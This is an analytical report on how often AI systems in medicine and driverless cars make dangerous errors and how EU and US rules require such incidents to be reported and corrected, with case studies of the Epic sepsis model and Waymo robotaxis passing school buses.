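The number of people whom a chatbot wrongly keeps from emergency care is roughly

users × share with an emergency × miss rate × share who follow the advice

Suppose 10 million people describe symptoms to a chatbot each week, and one in 200 has an emergency. That makes 50,000 emergencies. If the chatbot misses 5% of them, it gives 2,500 people dangerous advice, and if 40% of those people follow it, 1,000 a week stay away from hospital when they should go. With a miss rate of 52%, the number would be 10,400. (All these inputs are invented. For scale, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, although many of them want help with a lab result or a diet.)

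The same method works for false alarms. If the chatbot wrongly tells 5% of the other 9.95 million people to go to hospital and 40% of them do, hospitals receive 199,000 needless visits a week, or about 200 for every person wrongly kept away. If the company then makes the chatbot more cautious, the miss rate might halve while the false-alarm rate rises to 8%. About 500 more people a week would get the emergency care they need, but hospitals would receive another 119,000 needless visits. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how full the hospitals are.

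### Why test results do not fit the formula

It is tempting to insert a published miss rate into this formula, but four things make that unreliable.

Researchers choose test cases to expose weaknesses, so the mix of illnesses in a test differs from the mix in real life. If nine in ten real emergencies were textbook cases that ChatGPT Health never missed, and the rest resembled the asthma and diabetes cases, its overall miss rate would be about 5% instead of 52%.

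Test messages are much more complete than real ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Language models working alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 44.2%. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the first message left out important facts. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but even a better model would lack any symptoms the user didn't mention.

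The share of people who follow AI medical advice is uncertain and probably differs between advice to wait and advice to seek care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes one study in which 60% of users who were told to seek more urgent care than they needed intended to follow the advice. In another, 53% of patients whom the tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Waiting takes less effort than travelling to a hospital, so people may follow wrong advice to wait more readily than wrong advice to go. Advice can also affect care after the patient arrives. In a field experiment described in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot brought its suggestions to their visits. The share of visits that ended with a prescription was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control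 group, and more visits included a diagnostic test.

Finally, the formula leaves out what people would have done without the chatbot. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group used web searches or their own knowledge and chose the right level of care about as often as the people with chatbots. Suppose that 10% of the 50,000 people with emergencies would have stayed at home anyway, and that 8% do so when they use the chatbot. Then 1,000 fewer people stay at home, even though the chatbot misleads 1,000 people who would otherwise have sought care. The chatbot in this example improves public safety on balance, but that does not make its errors acceptable if its maker could reduce them cheaply.

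To estimate the net effect, researchers would need to track what happens to real users. Until they do, a calculation like this is more useful for finding which input matters most than for estimating the number of deaths.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospital AI systems draw on measurements instead of a patient's description, and trained staff can see the patient. An AI alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, runs in the background and alerts staff when a patient's risk looks high. If the alarm misses a case, a nurse may still notice that the patient is getting worse, unless staff have come to rely on the alarm. A missed case can delay treatment, and each hour without treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

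The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a company whose patient-record software many US hospitals use. University of Michigan researchers checked its first version against 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of patients, according to an account published by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. If that 18% refers to hospital stays, only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

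Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction model, partly because of how it defined sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic had relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about when the illness begins. Every hospital that installed the model received this definition, and none could have corrected it by training its nurses better.

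The first version of the sepsis model also used the same fixed weights at every hospital, which is one way correlated failure can arise. Its performance still varied in external tests, which measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital was little evidence that the model would work well at another.

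Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and most of the earlier problem with false alarms remained. The researchers advise each hospital to validate the model locally and to silence some alerts.

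Local training makes it less likely that every hospital will miss the same kind of patient on the same day, but it does not remove errors in the shared design, such as a poor choice of inputs. It also gives each hospital a slightly different model to check, and small hospitals have fewer sepsis cases to check it with. A consumer chatbot, by contrast, uses one model for everyone. It may also fall outside the US medical device rules that cover the sepsis alarm.

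### Evidence of benefit

AI can also prevent human errors. It has raised detection rates in colonoscopy trials, and some evidence suggests that it helps in triage and ordinary clinics. In the systematic review of AI triage in primary care, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. No study attributed a serious adverse event to the AI, and one found that patients reached appropriate care sooner during the COVID-19 surge. The studies defined under-triage differently, so the low end of the range may partly reflect a stricter definition of harm.

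*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, conducted in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Expert reviewers more often rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the officers had the model, which cost about four US cents per patient.

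Decisions that looked better on paper did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial also shows how much of a system's advice a trained user can filter out. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs behind the system's most serious alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, but the experts considered the officers' decision whether to follow it unjustified in 716.

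No serious adverse event in the trial was traced to the AI. The trial had roughly 4,700 patients, so by the 3/p rule the AI could still cause one such event in every 1,600. That would be a small risk in one clinic, but at 10 million consultations a year it would mean more than 6,000 serious events. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

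## Who must report a dangerous output, and how quickly?

A clinic that treats a few thousand patients a year could use a faulty AI system for a long time without noticing a rare, serious error. A regulator that collects reports from every clinic is more likely to notice it. The EU's AI Act will require reports from providers of high-risk systems, and US regulators already collect them from carmakers and makers of medical devices. In the EU, a provider will have to report only if its AI probably contributed to serious harm, whereas a robotaxi company in the US has to report a serious crash whether or not its software was to blame.

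### Hazards and incidents

The EU requires providers to report only serious incidents, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* confirms. The AI Act defines these in almost the same words that Perset and Aranda used for serious AI incidents, the top level of the scale they drew up for the OECD. The lower levels are AI hazards, where harm is only plausible, and AI incidents. A serious AI incident involves death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

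Take a lift whose doors an AI system controls.

| What happens | OECD term | Deadline under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| The doors start to close on a passenger, and a separate sensor reopens them | AI hazard | No report |
| The doors bruise the passenger's arm | AI incident | No report |
| The doors break the arm, and the passenger needs surgery | Serious AI incident | 15 days |
| The doors kill the passenger | Serious AI incident | 10 days |

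The European Commission also counts medical treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening illness or lasting impairment as serious harm. The AI's provider may therefore have to report an error if a doctor discovers it late and the patient needs unplanned surgery to avoid permanent damage, but not if the doctor spots it before acting on it.

### From accident to report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the Act's text online. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* and the draft guidance together describe the following steps:

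1. The deployer, in this case the building's owner, tells the provider about the accident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission expects this within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24, the deployer takes over its duties.
2. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product rules, in the country where the accident happened.
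3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. The authority notifies the European Commission immediately, and has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The limits of 15 and 10 days are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a serious incident that also breaks EU law on a large scale across several countries.

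The reporting period starts on the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident. But an accident is a serious incident only if AI led to it, so a provider could argue that the period starts only when it has some reason to suspect its system. If an owner blames an accident on a worn door motor, for example, the reporting period may never start.

Providers can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. For example, a lift maker might know after three days only that the doors closed on someone who then died. It can report this without guessing at the cause.

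To preserve evidence, the provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's examples of alterations to consider include software updates, overwritten training data and changes to log files. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so it can notify the authority in the morning and correct a dangerous door controller the same afternoon. Keeping a copy of the faulty version would be wise, particularly if the provider updates its models every month.

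Since July 2026, some providers have a different recipient for their reports, the European Commission's AI Office. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, two groups will report there. The first is companies whose high-risk system runs on their own general-purpose model, and the second is providers of a high-risk system that is part of a very large online platform. The first group excludes regulated products, such as lifts, and critical infrastructure.

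### A wrong scan reading

The European Commission gives an example of indirect causation in which an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the reading, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. The AI's error is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have, even though the doctor made the decision.

The draft then excludes incidents due to unexpected errors by users. A doctor's failure to notice wrong advice is an error that providers should expect, because doctors in experiments often accept flawed advice. If the exclusion covered such failures, it could excuse most wrong advice, since a provider can always argue that the doctor should have noticed. Another of the Commission's examples supports reading the exclusion more narrowly: a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have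 been easy to identify.

Causation is harder to judge when an error only raises the chance of harm. Software that ranks emergency calls is also on the Act's high-risk list. Suppose it wrongly gives 100 people low priority, and their ambulances arrive late. If 25 of them die and 20 would have died anyway, the errors caused five deaths. But the chance that the delay caused any particular one of the 25 deaths is only 20%. If the provider reported only deaths that the AI more likely than not caused, it would report none of the 25.

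The draft guidance mentions both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" without choosing between them. The Act's wording is looser, particularly for deaths, which a provider must report on suspicion. It would make sense for the final guidance to follow the Act here and to tell providers to look for patterns across cases.

### Is a repaired blackout irreversible?

Suppose an AI system helps cause a five-day blackout. Engineers then find no damage to the grid and restore everyone's supply. The disruption is serious by the European Commission's standard, because it threatened lives, but probably not irreversible.

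The Commission's signs of irreversibility include the loss of specialised equipment that is hard to replace, infrastructure that needs rebuilding, records that nobody can reconstruct, and contamination of water, soil or air. If the blackout also destroyed a large transformer, it could meet the test even though engineers would eventually install a new one. "Irreversible" therefore seems closer in meaning to "slow to put right" than to "permanent". Contamination doesn't always fit that meaning, because bad water that waterworks staff could flush out of the pipes within a day might still count as irreversible, while five days without power would not.

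In the first two days of a blackout, operators may not know whether they have lost any equipment. In that case the Commission wants an initial report.

A blackout could still qualify after it is fully repaired if it hurt people. If a patient dies when a ventilator's battery runs out, the deadline for reporting it is 10 days. But somebody has to connect that death to the blackout and the blackout to the AI, and Texas officials took months to count the deaths from the 2021 storm. A test based on how many people lost an essential service, and for how long, would be easier to apply in the first two days.

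### Reports under other laws

Medical devices and much infrastructure already have reporting rules, and the AI Act mostly leaves the reporting of physical harm in those areas to them. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, its provider must report under Article 73 only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. AI that reads scans is normally a medical device, so the provider in the Commission's example of indirect causation would not usually have to report the injury under Article 73.

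EU medical device law sets reporting deadlines similar to those in the AI Act. Its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so it covers some near misses that the AI Act leaves out.

Operators of critical infrastructure must already report incidents under two other EU laws, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the cybersecurity directive NIS2. As the European Commission describes them, the first requires notice within 24 hours of an incident that disrupts an essential service or could do so. The second requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Both apply even if the damage is reversible. The Commission concludes that, for AI in critical infrastructure, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, such as when a system repeatedly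 cuts off power to poor districts first.

That conclusion seems too broad. The Act's exemption covers providers that have an equivalent duty, and the two directives mainly bind the operators of grids and waterworks. A software company that sells a control system to a grid may have no such duty. If the Commission's reading prevails, the two-day limit for infrastructure will almost never apply, even though the draft explains it at length. An operator's report may also describe the outage without mentioning the AI, and other utilities that use the same software would then get no warning.

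Article 73 also doesn't cover cars, aircraft or trains. The July amendment removed machinery too, though the draft guidance still lists it as covered. Forecasts of electricity demand are also excluded if the Commission's draft on classification stands. Where physical harm is the concern, Article 73 now mainly covers lifts, toys, gas appliances, pressure equipment and a few listed uses, such as ranking emergency calls.

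### A duty without anyone to perform it

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment did not change the Act's general start date. But Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended dates, shows that the postponement also covers the rules defining a high-risk system, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, it seems that no system is legally high-risk and no provider has to report.

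The exemption for older systems appears to cover reporting, even after the rules start. A lift controller that was on the market before August 2028 and has not changed significantly could injure someone in 2030 without its provider having to report the injury under the Act.

The guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's web notice *AI Act* (2025) didn't announce the draft and a reporting template until 26 September 2025. It invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out by December. The draft has obvious gaps, including an unfinished sentence, which breaks off after "if", on when providers should contact the organisations that certify products.

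Developers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the deadlines. OpenAI has already disclosed one incident to the AI Office, according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has collected crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names and covers driverless cars and cars whose software steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if nobody has shown that the software caused the crash. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back a second before impact.

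In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For cars with a supervising driver, a crash no longer counts merely because a vehicle needed towing. Companies report lesser crashes of driverless cars monthly, and now only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crash counts from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

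NHTSA publishes data on each crash, which other people can use to check a company's claims. But companies may ask it to withhold the details an outside engineer would need most: the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

The number of reports also depends on how much a company knows. A carmaker whose vehicles send data over a mobile network learns of many crashes that a competitor without such data would miss, so it can look more dangerous just because it is better informed. This is less of a problem for driverless fleets, because the operator is normally monitoring the cars. But the operator still writes the reports and can leave things out, as Cruise did when it omitted from its first two reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

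### Device reports to the FDA

Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would likely cause either if it recurred. If an event calls for urgent action to protect the public, manufacturers have five working days. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions, though staff and patients can do so voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database without patients' names.

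| | Article 73 | US crash order | FDA device reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, or deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Companies NHTSA names | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
| Trigger | Serious harm with a likely link to AI | A crash with the system recently on | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
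| Publication | Article 73 does not require it | Yes, with some details withheld | Yes |

Because of its rule on malfunctions, the FDA's system is the only one of the three that covers some near misses. But a malfunction is a failure to meet specifications or to perform as intended, and a learned model's specifications allow for some errors. If a maker states that its software finds 90% of tumours, a missed tumour may be one of the expected 10% rather than a malfunction. A hospital would need many cases to show that the software was finding only 80%. The European Commission's draft is better on this point because it lists misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction, though a provider still reports one only if serious harm follows.

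### Errors that nobody reports

Several events of the kinds described in earlier sections would probably produce no report under these rules.

| Event | Why there may be no report |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi brakes late and just misses a cyclist | There was no crash |
| Stalled robotaxis delay an ambulance in a power cut | There was no crash |
| A radiologist spots a tumour that the software missed | The hospital has no duty, and the miss may be within specification |
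| A low demand forecast contributes to a power cut | The forecast is not high-risk in the EU |
| A chatbot tells someone with severe asthma to wait, and they die at home | Nobody may connect the death with the chat |

Leaving out near misses loses considerable information, because they are far more common than disasters and often have the same cause. In the waterworks example, limiters stop all but about one of the 500 bad chlorine doses across 500 cities each year. Together, the cities would send about one report a year if they reported only harm, but about ten a week if they also reported every dose a limiter stopped.

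If an update made bad doses ten times as frequent, reports of near misses would rise to nearly 100 a week, and a regulator could spot the problem within days. If the cities reported only harm, the first report would come after about five weeks on average. People would already be drinking unsafe water by then, and a regulator could mistake a single case for bad luck. The European Commission describes the duty to report as an early warning system, but the warning will often come after somebody has died.

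### Do reports identify AI as the cause?

The best direct evidence comes from the FDA's database. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

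Those reports all concerned products already known to contain AI. Reviewers who knew this still could not judge a third of the cases, so reports that never mention AI are likely to be harder to judge. "Potentially related" is also a weak finding, because the reviewers had only the written reports and could not examine the devices. The study cannot show how many injuries went unreported, but its figures are a good reason not to treat a low count of AI incidents as evidence of safety.

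The crash order avoids this difficulty by basing the duty to report on whether the system was on. A similar rule for hospitals could require every report of a death or serious injury to name any AI system used in the patient's care, with its version number. Staff could usually find that out in minutes, while working out the cause might take months. Investigators could then compare cases across hospitals and look for a pattern that no single report would reveal.

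### The case against wider reporting

Reports take time to write and review. Suppose an AI product gives a million outputs a year, 1% of them wrong, and each error takes an hour to report and half an hour to review. Handling every error would take 15,000 hours a year, or about eight full-time jobs. Most of the errors would be harmless, and reviewers who read thousands of harmless cases may overlook the dangerous ones. The European Commission defends limiting reports to serious incidents partly because this filters out reports that need no action.

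Duplicate reporting is already a problem. A utility might have to report a faulty update under both NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and under data protection law if the update exposed personal data. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The EU is considering a single entry point for such reports. But a law-firm briefing, *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), notes that the proposal was still before the European Parliament in August and that the entry point would not be ready until at least 18 months after adoption.

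Wider reporting can also discourage honesty. If a regulator publishes raw counts, the hospital that looks hardest for errors may appear the most dangerous. Aviation has partly solved this by letting crews report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce safety rules.

These objections are strong against requiring a full report for every error, but much weaker against requiring a count. The waterworks could send a monthly count of its limiter's interventions, broken down by software version, at almost no cost. The FDA already lets many manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. But summaries are not much use unless they are public. In 2019 the FDA ended an older summary programme after journalists found that it had kept a large number of malfunctions out of the public database.

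## What can regulators do next, and does it work?

A regulator that learns of a dangerous output can question the company, investigate, press for a repair and sometimes take the product out of use. Cars in the United States normally stay on the road while most of this happens.

### The steps for road vehicles

US law requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, death or injury, and to repair it free of charge. The repair counts as a recall even if the car only downloads new software. A manufacturer can start a recall itself, or NHTSA can order one.

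| Step | Trigger | Legal force | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Complaints, crash reports, news stories | None | – |
| Preliminary evaluation | Signs of a possible defect | Opens a public file but does not restrict the product | 8 months |
| Information request | Questions during an investigation | The company must answer or face daily fines | Set in each letter |
| Engineering analysis | A suspected defect that needs closer study | The same power to demand answers, plus tests and inspections | 18 months |
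| Recall request letter | NHTSA's experts think a recall is needed | The company can refuse | – |
| Recall order | A final decision, after an initial one and a public meeting | Binding, but the company can fight it in court | – |
| Recall query | Doubts about a recall's scope or effect | Can lead to a new or wider recall | 8 months |

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives the target times and states that no set number of complaints is needed to open an investigation. In May 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 258 Zoox robotaxis after their sudden braking led to rear-end collisions. The closing document lists only four incidents, and the case it describes ended in a recall.

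NHTSA seldom has to issue an order, because a company that expects one usually recalls the product first. This avoids years in court, but it lets the company write the official description of the defect and choose the remedy. NHTSA would generally need a court's help to take cars off the road while it is still investigating.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation because of one media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened already.

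| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version it later blames |
| 22 September 2025 | A robotaxi passes the bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a software fix |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 3 December 2025 | NHTSA sends an information request |
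| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 driving systems |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

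The school district in Austin, Texas, was unusually well placed to notice the violations because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In a November 2025 letter, Austin ISD (2025) reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. In one case, a student was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but such a delay cannot explain the violations in December and January.

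The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. NHTSA's head of defect investigations then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The email contained no orders, and Waymo declined to stop.

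NHTSA then sent a compulsory request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It set a deadline of 20 January and warned of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The agency asked for video of each incident, the software version, the part played by remote staff and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters matters most for judging the error rate, because 24 violations in 500 encounters would be far worse than 24 in 50,000.

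In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

### Twelve days to install

Waymo owned every affected car, so it could update the whole fleet in 12 days, and it finished more than three weeks before it filed the recall. An ordinary recall can take years to reach most cars, and some owners never bring theirs in. But it is harder to check that a change to learned software has worked than to check that a cracked part has been replaced. The only direct evidence is how the cars behave afterwards, and the situations that matter may be rare.

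If violations in Austin occurred at 1.5 a week before the fix, then by the 3/p rule, applied to weeks instead of trials, it would take two school weeks without a violation to show that the rate had fallen at all. It would take 20 such weeks, more than half a school year, to show a 90% fall. Austin added five violations between 20 November and mid-January, a period of about five school weeks excluding holidays. At the old rate, seven or eight would be expected, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so those weeks could not show whether the fix had helped.

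A fix can also correct one fault and leave the hazard in place. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the accident investigators' preliminary account. No correction to the rule about priority vehicles would have prevented this error, because it was made by the remote worker, who was meant to be the safeguard.

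In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers even the earlier incidents. The recall report describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then drove on, but he writes that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed. If he is right, the recall addressed only part of the problem.

NHTSA opened the recall query because most of the incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The later incidents are strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but weak evidence about how much it helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine school weeks before the fix, while about 35 passed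 between the fix and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix even if the rate had not changed, so a bare majority could mean that the rate fell.

Outsiders can't check, because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. In Austin that would cover about 20 school weeks, roughly enough to support a claim that the rate had fallen 90% since autumn 2025. It would be much weaker evidence for cities whose buses have no cameras. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but a district can document only the incidents it has some way to record.

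### Approval or self-certification

Some design questions, such as whether a car should have a steering wheel, need answering before there are reports like those from Austin. A regulator can check the design beforehand, as European authorities do when they approve a type of car before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA then buys some of those on sale and tests them.

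Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedals, and put dozens on the streets of Austin on 3 September 2026. A day later NHTSA began investigating whether they complied with the standards, including an audit of the "process and technical data" behind Tesla's certification, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis a day after he began* (2026). Under an approval system, Tesla would have had to show that the Cybercab complied before carrying passengers.

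Self-certification lets a safe design reach the road sooner and spares the agency from checking every model. It works adequately when a standard is precise and a violation is easy to see, such as a missing mirror. But federal standards have traditionally covered equipment, so a car can meet all of them without anyone having tested how well its software drives.

Approval might not have caught the school-bus fault either. An update introduced the fault after Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, so a one-off approval at launch would have come years too early. European rules require a manufacturer to seek renewed approval for updates that affect what the authority approved. Even then, an examiner would have found the fault only if the tests included checking whether a car that had stopped for a school bus stayed there.

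### Suspending a permit

States can act faster than NHTSA if they license the service. California's motor vehicle department can suspend a driverless permit immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. After the crash with the fire engine, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed within a day. Two months later, the department suspended Cruise's permits, 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

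A permit is a conditional permission, so the state does not have to identify the faulty code or prove a defect that would stand up in court. The company has to show that it is fit to return. A federal recall puts most of that work on the agency, although it covers the whole country, whereas Cruise's cars in Texas were outside California's reach. (Cruise stopped them voluntarily two days later.)

Austin had no such power because Texas law bars cities from regulating driverless cars. A new requirement for state authorisation was not yet in force when the school district wrote to Waymo. The district could send tickets, which Bot Mutiny puts at $300 each, so twenty-four would come to $7,200.

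### Medical devices: classes and change plans

For medical devices, the FDA also uses "recall" for repairs made where the product stands, which it calls corrections, as well as for removals. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it, and can then order a recall. Unlike NHTSA, it grades each recall by the danger:

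| Class | Danger from the faulty product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

A recall would probably be Class I if an update made stroke-detection software miss blocked vessels, and might be Class III if the update printed the wrong date format on a report. A hospital with 30 notices can use the grades to decide which to read first.

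The FDA can also authorise updates in advance. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan sets out the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and its assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that reads scans might let the maker retrain it monthly and release each version that finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of 1,000 cases.

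This handles frequent updates better than a single approval or a recall after the event, because the pass mark is set before the maker has a version it wants to sell. Its weakness is that it can miss side effects, since a plan tests what its writers expect a change to affect. Waymo's August release was meant to change predictions about other road users, but it also disrupted how the cars behaved at school buses. A plan therefore needs to test a broad set of old cases as well as the ones closest to the change.

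### Corrective powers under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the national market surveillance authority evaluates an AI system if it has good reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall applies to systems already in use, and for software it can mean disabling them.

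If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure stands and the other countries must follow it. An authority can also demand action on a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous, which is useful when a learned model has faults that no standard covers.

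These powers are stronger on paper than NHTSA's, particularly the short deadline and the ability to restrict a product before a court has ruled. But authorities have hardly used them, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The powers do not cover cars, and regulated products such as lifts may follow the procedures in their own laws. An authority also needs engineers who can evaluate a model, and 15 working days is less time than it took to tell from Austin's figures whether a fix had worked.

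### How fast is escalation?

In the school-bus case, the federal process moved quickly at first. Waymo decided on its fix 13 days after NHTSA opened the evaluation and filed the recall 54 days after the opening. It is uncertain whether the investigation caused the fix and the recall. According to Waymo's chronology, its engineers were already studying a rise in such incidents in October, but Koopman thinks the company reacted only to public pressure.

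NHTSA has been much slower to establish whether the fix worked. Its preliminary evaluation lasted 385 days, against a target of eight months, and then became the recall query. If NHTSA meets its target for the query, it will finish in July 2027, nearly two years after the faulty release, and Waymo will have replaced that software many times by then.

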